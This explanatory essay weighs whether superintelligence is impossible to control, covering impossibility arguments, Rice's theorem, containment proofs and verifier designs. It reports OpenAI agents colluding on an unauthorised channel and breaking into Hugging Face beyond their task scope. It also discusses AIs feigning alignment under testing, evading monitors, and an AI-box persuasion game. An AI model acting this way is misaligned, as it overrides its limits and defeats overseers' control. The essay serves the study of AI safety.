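# Is superintelligence impossible to control in principle, and would that justify banning it?

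## Superintelligence, control and alignment: the terms of the dispute

Some researchers hold that humans could never control an artificial superintelligence, however long they worked on the problem. Superintelligence here means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis's announcement of his 2024 book, that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. He adds that engineers cannot find a safe design because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist." If he is right, a large part of AI safety research is a search for a design that cannot exist, and a ban on superintelligence starts to look like the only sensible policy.

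Forrest Landry, a philosopher and writer, goes further. In a 2023 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he argues that nobody can, even in principle, build a general AI with a constraint that makes it act for human benefit, and that general AI is guaranteed to become misaligned with the interests of humans and of life in general. Remmelt Ellen, who leads research projects on the limits of AI control, has written up this reasoning for AI safety researchers. In the comments under *The control problem*, his post on the forum LessWrong, Ellen credits Landry with all of the post's technical argument, so the two count as one line of thought.

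Many people want superintelligence banned without believing that it is impossible to control in principle. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) for a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely, which suggests that the institute thinks this condition could be met. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing writers on AI risk, object to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like modern methods" in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That wording leaves open whether other methods might be acceptable. Yampolskiy's policy proposals are milder than his claim might suggest. In the book announcement, he suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and he wants more money for safety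 research because he thinks effort makes AI safer even if it never makes it perfectly safe.

### What the words cover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the level below superintelligence, a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a human can. People who call AI uncontrollable do not all mean the same level of AI.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, chooses the hardest case he can think of, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself into more capable versions. He reasons, correctly, that anyone who solves the hardest case can handle the easier ones. But a proof that nobody can control a self-rewriting superintelligence would not show that nobody can control one that does not modify its own code. Yampolskiy grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between to future work. To argue that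 the hardest case matters for everyone, he relies on a forecast that advancing technology will eventually force people to face it.

Landry and Ellen write about AGI instead, using their own definition. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen says a general AI acts in many domains, can always modify itself, and runs on an effectively arbitrary top-level procedure. From this he concludes that no one can decide whether its builders alone fixed all of its intentions. This last claim puts part of the argument's conclusion into the definition. If engineers built a very clever machine and could show where all its aims came from, it would not count as AGI by this standard, and the argument would not apply to it.

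Control is the lasting ability of humans to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever its goals. A passenger with a working brake pedal, for example, has control of a car even if the car's goal is to keep going. Ellen defines control more abstractly: system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about the states of the world that A desires. In practice, he says, engineers have to detect a system's effects, model them, simulate where they lead, compare the result with some reference, and then correct the effects. Landry thinks each of these steps faces a barrier, sometimes mathematical and sometimes physical.

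Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what humans intend or value, whether or not they can still stop it. Yampolskiy quotes a formal version from a researcher named Worley. Take humanity, H, and an AI, A, facing a set of choices X, and let U_H and U_A be the scores that each of them gives to a choice. Then A is aligned with H over X if, for every pair of choices x and y in X:

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

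The formula means that the AI likes y at least as much as x whenever humanity does. This is slightly too permissive, since an AI indifferent between all outcomes would satisfy it. It also works only if humanity has a consistent set of scores, which Worley himself doubts. But it shows how little alignment has to do with control, because nothing in it concerns who can switch off whom. A perfectly obedient system in the hands of a murderer is under control but badly aligned with everyone else, while a benevolent system that nobody can switch off is aligned but not under control, which may not be a problem.

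Yampolskiy's "control problem" combines control and alignment. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while also benefiting from a superior intelligence. He wants a perfect solution, because where extinction is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Ellen's "safety" is less demanding in that it only requires conditions on Earth to stay within the range humans need to survive, but they must stay there forever, or in practice for over a thousand years. A guarantee that the chance of disaster over the next century was one in a million would meet neither standard.

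### "Please stop the car!"

To show how many things "control" can mean, Yampolskiy imagines a passenger in a smart self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" He then describes four ways the car might respond.

Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so immediately, even in the middle of the highway. It interprets commands almost literally, as Yampolskiy thinks assistants like Siri do. The passenger keeps full authority but has no protection from their own foolish orders.

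Under implicit control, the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road. The passenger still decides that the car will stop, but leaves the time and place to the car.

Aligned control requires more trust from the passenger. The car infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives on to the next rest stop. It acts on its interpretation of the order, so the passenger can no longer count on the order being followed literally. This is the most helpful response so far if the interpretation is right, but it is worse than literal obedience if the passenger felt ill or saw something on the road.

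Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order. The AI stops the car at the gym because it predicts that the passenger could benefit from a workout. The passenger has given up the decision, and Yampolskiy says that the AI is now in control. He considers avoiding the trade-off by merging human and machine into a single cyborg, but expects the slower human brain to become a bottleneck and eventually play no part.

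Yampolskiy uses examples like this to argue that leaving people in charge isn't safe, because they give contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, but that if an AI makes the decisions, people are no longer in charge. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety." The first half of this argument is a criticism more of people than of machines. A car that always obeyed its passenger would be completely under control, but Yampolskiy would still count it as a failure because a drunk passenger could give it dangerous orders.

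The example also leaves open what happens when the passenger objects, since all four types describe only how the car interprets an order or acts without one. Suppose the car is heading for the rest stop and the passenger shouts that they want to get out right now. If the car pulls over, the passenger can still correct and stop it, even though it used its own judgment first. If it drives on because it is sure that it knows better, the passenger has lost control. Both cars fit the description of aligned control. With a superintelligence, most of the worry is about the passenger's second order, which a very capable system might have a reason to ignore.

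### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it wants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, sorts proposed control methods into two classes. One class, capability control, limits the harm a system can do. For example, engineers might run the system in a restricted environment, such as a computer with no outside connections, so that it has no way to carry out a harmful plan.

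Motivational control, the other class, means designing a system so that it has no motive to cause harm. One example is a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Yampolskiy quotes among the more hopeful views. Russell would give a machine the task of serving human preferences that it does not know at the start and has to learn by observing people. He thinks the huge written and filmed record of human behaviour gives it plenty to learn from. He also thinks that a single household robot cooking the family cat would put its whole industry out of business, so companies will have good commercial reasons to get this right.

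Capability control corresponds roughly to control, and motivational control to alignment. The match is inexact because an off switch, for instance, is a capability method but only works on a system that cannot block it or does not want to. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability methods are temporary measures at best, and he thinks designers probably have to build in the right motives from the start, not after deployment. The impossibility claim therefore has to show that both classes of method fail, since an argument that no box could hold a superintelligence would not rule out one that is willing to stay inside.

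### How the claim developed

The worry about controlling intelligent machines is much older than the claim that superintelligence is impossible to control in principle. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that if people set a machine going and cannot interfere with it in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His advice makes sense only if choosing the purpose carefully can help.

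Yudkowsky used the name "friendly AI" for a superintelligence with good aims. By the 2000s some people were already dismissing it as impossible, usually on the grounds that a powerful enough AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. Yudkowsky, who is now among the best-known pessimists about AI, thought this was hasty. In a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy quotes at length, he compared it to declaring that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine or fly to the Moon. He argued that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, including the human one, so a single counterexample would refute it. Although he didn't accept that the problem was impossible, he thought it likely that no one would solve it in time.

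In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) tried to shift the burden of proof. He pointed out that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they put resources into it, and said he knew of no proof or even rigorous argument that the AI control problem has a solution. He then said he would show that it has none. The paper is not entirely consistent, though, because in the next section he writes that the status of the problem is not currently known "with any degree of confidence". Both statements are also in the 2022 journal version. In *The uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for general readers, he presents the claim that the problem has no solution as his view.

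Others have been less careful with it. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American, cites the 2022 paper for the claim that "we now know there is no solution".

Ellen's circle has been more open about the lack of a formal proof. The organisers of the *Limits to control workshop*, who invited both Yampolskiy and Landry, describe their starting point as a hypothesis that calls for serious investigation. In *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on one of Ellen's projects, the organisers say that no one has yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves AGI uncontainable from sound premises, which the project aimed to do. More recently, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims to prove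 that any procedure for certifying a very expressive AGI as safe will make mistakes, fail to certify some safe systems, or need an impractical amount of computation.

The prominent campaigns for prohibition have developed alongside this work but mostly independently of it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed the Future of Life Institute's statement in October 2025. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argued in the magazine Persuasion for an international prohibition on the ground that no technical solution is "in sight".

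### Five families of argument

The arguments for impossibility fall into five families:

- Undecidability: no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether that program is safe, an argument that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk trace back to Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*.
- Limits on checking learned systems: no one can test, verify or filter a system that learned its behaviour from data thoroughly enough to rule out disaster.
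- The intelligence gap: people cannot predict or restrain something far smarter than they are, least of all forever.
- Undefined values: humans disagree with each other and with themselves, so "human values" give an AI no single target to match.
- Evolution: whatever goals their designers give them, selection will favour self-sustaining machines that make the Earth suit machines and not living things, a process that Landry and Ellen call substrate-needs convergence.

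## What "impossible in principle" means, and how it differs from "too hard in time"

The five families of argument don't all use "impossible" in the same sense. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguishes two uses of the word. Some people mean that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules the thing out, and others mean "I can't see any way to do that." He had once dismissed both a precise theory of intelligence and friendly AI as impossible, but some years later he was working on both. He admits that he had only ever meant the word in the second sense.

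Being unable to think of a way to do something is weak evidence that it's impossible. Yudkowsky used to play a game in which he was an AI locked in a box and tried to talk another person into letting him out. One opponent couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI might say to win, took the bet, and lost. Yudkowsky reports in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that he won three games out of five. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check how he did it. Still, people can just as easily make the same mistake about alignment, and think it is hopeless because they can't imagine a solution.

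### Five grades of impossibility

There are several grades between a proof and a missed deadline:

1. Mathematics rules it out. Nobody can trisect every angle with only a ruler and compass.
2. Physics rules it out. No arrangement of gears will turn forever and do useful work without fuel.
3. It is beyond human ability. No unaided person will beat the chess program Stockfish in a match, though no law of nature forbids a human from finding the winning moves.
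4. It is beyond present methods. Salamanders regrow lost limbs, so biology allows it, but no doctor knows how to regrow a human arm.
5. Nobody can do it before the deadline. Engineers know how to build a suspension bridge, but they can't build one by next Friday.

Trisection shows what a real impossibility proof involves. Start with a line of length 1. As Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard* explains, a ruler and compass can then produce a new length only if some combination of integers, the four arithmetic operations and square roots expresses it. Trisecting a 60° angle would mean constructing the length x = cos 20°, and the triple-angle formula of school trigonometry gives

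8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

No combination of the permitted operations solves this equation, so nobody can trisect 60° with a ruler and compass, and no method using only them can trisect every angle.

The proof that a compass and straightedge can't trisect every angle has two limits. It applies only to those tools, and adding two marks to the straightedge makes it possible to trisect any angle. It also doesn't rule out trisecting many particular angles, such as a right angle, because 30° is easy to construct. A proof about controlling AI could have the same limits. Engineers might use tools that the proof didn't consider, or build a system that is one of the easy cases.

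The impossibility of perpetual motion is a result in physics. The first two laws of thermodynamics, which Physics World gives as notorious examples of impossibility principles, rule out getting energy from nothing and moving heat from a colder body to a warmer one without using energy. We can prove things about every possible set of gears, as Yudkowsky points out, because we understand gears, but nobody understands minds that well.

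The claims about AI span all five grades. The undecidability argument rests on Rice's theorem, which is real mathematics, and the dispute is over what the theorem covers. Landry and Ellen appeal to both mathematical and physical barriers, so they aim for the top two grades, but Ellen's circle concedes that it has no formal theorem yet. Yampolskiy also aims for the top grade, since he quotes Yudkowsky's two meanings and says he wants to establish the mathematical kind of impossibility. But his premise that the less intelligent can't permanently control the more intelligent looks more like a claim about human ability, which people can extend with tools, as a chess player would by using one copy of Stockfish to hold their own against another.

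The values argument fits this distinction less neatly. If "human values" doesn't refer to a single target, then the problem isn't clearly defined, and it has to be before anyone can judge how hard it is to solve.

OpenAI gave an example of the fourth grade in 2023, when it announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence. It said that its techniques at the time relied on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. That claim applies only to those techniques. The judgment that control is too hard to achieve in time belongs in the bottom two grades.

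### Four claims that people run together

"Safe superintelligence is impossible" can mean at least four things:

- No safe system exists, even among designs that nobody has thought of.
- Safe systems may exist, but nobody can build one on purpose.
- Nobody can certify any system as safe.
- No single method can correctly certify or reject every system.

The last of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose we call a computer program safe if it never prints the word "fire". Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe. But a program that prints "hello" and stops is safe, its author made it safe on purpose, and anyone who reads the code can certify that it is.

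The claim that no single method works on every system is weaker than the claim that no method works on any system. The weaker claim still allows a method that works on the one system somebody wants to run. Engineers can choose which programs to run and discard any design they can't check. They could keep Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe program, since people can verify its source code. Neither tic-tac-toe nor "hello" is a superintelligence, so these examples show that the lack of a universal checker doesn't rule out a safe system, but not that a very capable system could be safe.

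One of the other claims can also be true while another is false. A lock with a fifty-digit combination has a number that opens it, but a thief with one guess can't pick that number on purpose. Parents often set out to raise kind children and succeed, though nobody can certify the result.

Writers easily slip between these claims. Yampolskiy says that the control problem is not solvable, and then that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI" that never reaches 100% safety. That conclusion is about guarantees, and a system without one could still never hurt anyone. The title of Großmann (2026), *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, suggests that no aligned system can exist. In the text he makes a serious but much weaker claim, that no one can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended use. He also says that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted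 conditions, and that worst-case theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

### The in-time judgment

The best-known statement of the in-time view is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is unconditional, but the central thesis, as quoted in the *IABIED Book Review*, covers only AI built with something close to present methods, as does the book's online companion. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeps the same restriction in a blog post from May, which predicts catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods" (MIRI, 2026).

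MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, because computers are faster than brains and much easier to upgrade. It also argues that a system that can finish long, complicated projects has to keep going when it meets obstacles, and that a person who wants to change its goals or switch it off is an obstacle. It concludes that developers need to get the goals right before the system becomes powerful.

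MIRI thinks present methods are badly suited to this. Developers train an AI by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing its goals into it, and they don't understand how the resulting network works. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for junk food. It splits the problem into outer alignment (choosing the right goal) and inner alignment (getting any chosen goal into the system), and considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty. The old story of the genie who grants a badly worded wish assumes that inner alignment is already solved, because the genie is trying to grant the wish.

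MIRI doesn't think testing solves the problem. Engineers usually learn by watching things fail, but a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over has good reason to behave, and a failure by one that is strong enough may leave nobody to learn from it.

The last part of the case compares how soon AI more capable than any human might arrive with how long alignment might take. MIRI's researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out such AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They think alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. They also doubt that a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few people can tell a workable proposal from a deadly one. Without an aggressive response from governments, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90%.

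None of this makes alignment impossible in principle, and MIRI expects that AI can be built without these defects. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work. With that book, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of the sigmoid, a complicated function that most neural networks used for decades even though it passed training signals badly through many layers. The replacement that became popular was max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The only obstacle to using it earlier was that people didn't know it would work.

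Yudkowsky also sets a far lower standard for success than Yampolskiy. He says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some crucial task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Yampolskiy, who rejects partial safety, would call that a failure. So Yudkowsky is more alarming about the near future, even though he makes the weaker claim about what is possible.

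MIRI now says that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. *The Problem* words the condition as a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would likewise halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without the risks, and would leave today's safe applications available. Großmann objects that MIRI treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all, when it changes with the world around it. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but scientists could agree that a design won't kill everyone without thinking that alignment had been solved for good.

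"In time" is a slightly misleading name, because Yudkowsky thinks researchers lack retries as well as time. He says that human science could solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. A ban could provide the hundred years but not the retries, since MIRI holds that a theory of alignment gets its real test only once, when a system far smarter than humans could actually take over. Yudkowsky writes that either the deadline or the single try alone would be an enormous threat by historical standards. Someone who holds the in-time view and wants a long pause therefore has to hope that researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker systems and theory.

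### What would change each view

The judgment that control is too hard in time should change with new evidence about how soon superintelligence will arrive or how long it will take to learn to control it. MIRI's own opinions have changed in this way. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 2017 its leaders grew more worried that such AI might come fairly soon, and by 2020 they had become pessimistic that alignment research would succeed in time. Good news could make the judgment more optimistic. For example, researchers might learn to read a network's goals from its internals and correctly predict how a larger system would behave when it had a real opportunity to disobey. A long stall in AI progress would also help, because it would give researchers more time.

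Good behaviour in tests would count for much less, and critics object to this. The post *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* discusses the charge that no evidence could refute the book. It summarises the later chapters as saying that there is nothing to test alignment on, and adds that today's leading AIs probably know when they are being tested. The charge is partly right, because if misaligned systems behave well until they can win, good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment. But evidence could still refute the forecasts about timing and the claim that nobody can see inside these systems. A review in Lawfare makes what seems the better objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle how hard alignment is, and perhaps can't. While that question is open, an estimate of 90% is hard to justify.

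Different evidence bears on the in-principle claim. A single superintelligence that people had built and demonstrably kept under control would refute it, and a false premise would defeat the argument for it. No number of failures would confirm it, just as failed attempts to trisect an angle with compass and straightedge don't prove that the task is impossible. A valid proof whose premises fit machines people could actually build should persuade someone who doubts the claim.

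Observation cannot refute a strict enough version of the claim that superintelligence is impossible to control. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that capable AI systems can face an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can fully assure their safety. If a superintelligence behaved perfectly for fifty years, someone who defines control as a 100% guarantee could still correctly object that it might misbehave in year fifty-one. Only a proof of safety would answer that objection. Yampolskiy's standard is therefore very hard to meet, but the world could still turn out fine even if nobody ever meets it.

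### Two recent cases

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Großmann notes that METR called it a "misalignment incident", and that the agents recognised the attack was unintended but carried on. One of them wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

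Containment and motivation both failed here, even though the company had strong reasons to prevent this. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The breach is good evidence for the view that control is too hard to achieve in time, which relies partly on doubts about how carefully AI companies work. The systems involved were also well short of superintelligence, and more capable ones should be harder to contain.

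The agents' escape from one particular arrangement still doesn't show that control is impossible in principle. Running them on a computer with no outside connection would have stopped this attack, and so would using agents that treated "outside intended scope" as a reason to quit. To prove that control is impossible in principle, someone would have to show that every other arrangement fails too.

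In the same month as METR's report, Anthropic reported progress in automated alignment research, where AI systems do some of the work of making AI systems safe. The progress was on a chosen set of failures. If the method keeps improving, it could speed up alignment research, the slower of MIRI's two clocks, so it is evidence against the judgment that control is too hard to achieve in time. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people can pick out the most important failures in advance.

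Yudkowsky doubts this, because he expects many of the problems of superintelligence not to appear at safe levels of capability. One such problem is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. He guesses that roughly half of the problems will first appear after that one, when developers can no longer trust how aligned an AI looks. MIRI also considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence. These are reasons to be cautious about how far the result extends, but they hardly justify ignoring it.

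Anthropic's result has the same limitation as the breach when used as evidence about whether control is impossible in principle. It shows only that the failures on one list could be fixed. Someone who believes control is impossible can accept this, because they claim that the list of failures is endless or that the worst one can't be fixed.

### Who has to prove what

The question is still open, and each side has tried to put the burden of proof on the other. Yampolskiy wants a proof first that the control problem is solvable, while Yudkowsky argues that anyone who calls it impossible must defend a claim about every possible mind.

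Yampolskiy is only partly right that computer scientists normally show a problem is solvable before working on it. It is sensible to check whether a problem is known to be unsolvable, but people often work on problems without knowing whether they have a solution. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries without knowing whether one existed. In engineering, producing a design may be the only convincing way to show that one is possible. A strict requirement to show solvability first would therefore rule out the research that could meet it. Yampolskiy doesn't apply the requirement that strictly, since he wants more money for safety research.

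Yudkowsky's logic is stronger, but his argument proves less than it seems to. Universal claims can sometimes be proved. The trisection proof covers every ruler-and-compass method that anyone will ever think of, because mathematicians understood those methods well enough to cover them all at once. His argument shows how strong a proof about AI would have to be, but leaves open whether one exists. His example of a friendly mind, a nice human being, is also rather weak. It refutes the claim that no mind can be friendly, but doesn't show that a mind far beyond human level can be, or that anyone could make one deliberately.

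Neither has met his own burden of proof, since Yampolskiy has no proof that covers every design and Yudkowsky has no design. But their views are closer than this suggests. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's passage and agrees that people should study the problem in detail before accepting that it can't be solved.

Navaie argues that when someone proposes to switch on a superintelligence, the burden of proof falls heavily on whoever says it is safe, because the harm could be irreversible and nobody can ethically test the system to the point of failure. He points to commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He doesn't suggest that number for AI, which lacks the accident statistics to support it, but he applies the same principle that worse possible failures call for stronger evidence.

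Alignment research is not close to this standard. In Navaie's pilot check of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he did all the coding himself, so this is weak evidence at most. Under his principle, a developer who can't show that a superintelligence is safe has failed to meet the burden, whether because no safe design exists or because nobody has found one yet.

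## Undecidability: the halting problem and Rice's theorem applied to AI

The argument from undecidability is the strongest candidate for the top grade of impossibility, because it rests on theorems that nobody disputes. It is much less clear that those theorems have any bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence.

### Programs that may never stop

Some programs finish, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. But it isn't always obvious which a program will do. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether this program would ever stop.

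The halting problem is to find a single method that can always correctly determine whether any given program will stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the idea with a librarian whose catalogue states, for every book, whether it will ever have a sequel. One author looks up her own book, then retires if the catalogue predicts a sequel and starts writing one if it doesn't, so the entry is wrong either way.

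The same trick works on programs. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that predicts whether any program will stop. We can then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, the program loops forever, and if it predicts that the program will run forever, the program stops.

This makes the halting problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every case. But the customer has only shown that one checker gets one program wrong. That checker might still be right about every program anyone wants to run, and a rival company's checker might be right about the customer's program.

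Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how the code is written, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting. But it does cover whether a program will print "fire". To see why no algorithm can always predict this, take a program that may or may not stop, turn off its own printing, and add a last line that prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" exactly when the old one finishes, so an algorithm that could always predict the printing would also solve the halting problem.

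### The proof about harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gave essentially this argument, with harming people in place of printing a word. The proof got a lot of press attention in 2021, when a journal published the final version under the same title.

They consider a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the results. To contain it, they want two functions:

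- Harm(R, D) answers TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it wouldn't.
- Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm answers TRUE, and lets it run if Harm answers FALSE.

The proof shows that nobody can write Harm:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
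3. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions. It runs T on I, and when that finishes it runs HarmHumans(), a command that harms people.
4. HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T finishes. So it harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Now work out Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it doesn't.
6. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

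The proof is valid, but it does not concern superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues make the connection by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program), and that the program's input can include any program and data. They also assume that its programming language includes at least one command that harms humans. They conclude from this that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

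An ordinary smartphone can also run any program, if we ignore the limits of its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this comparison. They point out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends with someone transmitting missile launch codes, yet we use phones every day. They doubt that we can be so relaxed about a superintelligence, but they admit that computability theory can't settle this. If the theorem applies equally to phones, we need some other argument to show that a superintelligence is more dangerous than a phone.

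"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" also applies Rice's theorem to the property of being superintelligent, and concludes that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. That would make a ban harder to enforce, but inspectors would have particular systems to examine, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent them from finding out what a particular system can do.

### Checking only one AI

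CSER, the Cambridge centre that replied to the paper, makes a similar point about safety by comparing it to mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

This reply is basically right, but it needs a qualification. The proof uses a single program, HaltHarm, which is two instructions long, and varies only its input. So an engineer can't avoid the theorem just by saying that there is only one AI to check.

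An AI assistant might obey the request "run this code, and when it finishes, open the dam". Whether it ever opens the dam depends on whether the code finishes, and no algorithm can predict that for every piece of code someone might send. To avoid this problem, the engineer has to restrict what the assistant accepts or what it does with the results. For example, the assistant could run any code but have no way to operate the dam.

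Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption leaves out this second option. An AI might be able to simulate every program, and its language might contain a harmful command, yet it might never let a simulation trigger that command. They quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, since they have reasons for choosing what to work through. It adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Operating systems are an even better example, because they are built to run programs their designers have never seen, and yet engineers have proved that one was implemented correctly.

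Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated an appeal to this kind of proof, and say that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works only for very restricted programs and inputs. They think such restrictions would make a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change useless, because it would need the whole state of the world as its input. CSER thinks the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so a machine could solve them without running arbitrary programs. Neither side proves its claim. How much a restricted system could do is an engineering question, and it matters far more than the theorem does.

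### Sound and complete verifiers

The function Control has to let a program run if and only if it is harmless. It must therefore be both sound, meaning it never passes an unsafe program, and complete, meaning it passes every safe one. The theorem shows that no algorithm can be both for every program and input.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. Neither is useful, but other sound verifiers are much better. For example, one could search for up to an hour for a proof that a program is harmless, pass the program if it finds one, and reject it otherwise. It always answers within the hour, and if its rules of proof are reliable, it never passes a harmful program.

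Suppose someone submits HaltHarm with the Goldbach program as T. The verifier won't find a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, so it will reject the program. This may well be a mistake, since most mathematicians think the conjecture is true, and if it is, the program would never hurt anyone. But nobody loses anything by not running a program that only searches for a counterexample and attacks people if it finds one.

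Every sound verifier will wrongly reject some safe programs. How much this matters depends on which programs it rejects, which the theorem doesn't specify. They might all be strange programs that nobody wants, or they might include every AI capable enough to be worth building. In the second case, requiring a sound verifier's approval would amount to a ban on capable AI.

In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might be possible, but say these would at best leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. However, a false alarm is very different from a missed catastrophe, and the only errors a sound verifier makes are false alarms.

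A controller could also let HaltHarm run T indefinitely and block HarmHumans() if the program ever reaches it, without predicting whether T will halt. Similarly, a bank can decline a payment that exceeds a customer's balance without having predicted that the customer would attempt it.

This is easy in the proof because the harm is a single labeled command. A superintelligence might do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent, or find a way around the monitor. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, as it would be if a monitor froze a robot surgeon mid-operation. These problems are serious, but they have little to do with undecidability, because even someone who could solve the halting problem would still have to say what counts as harm.

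### Building AI from proven parts

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can sort every possible AI into aligned and misaligned. They think developers should therefore design safety in from the start instead of trying to check arbitrary AIs after training. Designers who start with components proved safe, and combine them only in ways proved to preserve safety, can build an endless variety of safe systems. The second proof is essential because two safe components can be dangerous together, just as two household cleaners can give off poisonous gas when mixed.

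Their simplest example is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a number that is supposed to be the probability that the picture shows a cat. The network might output 1.7. If the designers add a final step that turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below 0 into 0, they can be certain that the output will always be between 0 and 1, even if they don't know how the network works.

The general version is a filter. A "judge" function checks each input and the system's proposed output, and if it rejects the output, the filter substitutes a harmless dummy output. The guarantee then comes from the filter, which can be much simpler than the AI. The filter can't judge an output until the system has finished computing it, so Melo and colleagues want AIs to have a built-in guarantee of halting, such as a counter that forces them to stop after a fixed number of steps.

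They say the main practical difficulty with this proposal is writing the judge function. They also say that halting only makes it possible in principle to check whether a system is aligned, and doesn't make it aligned.

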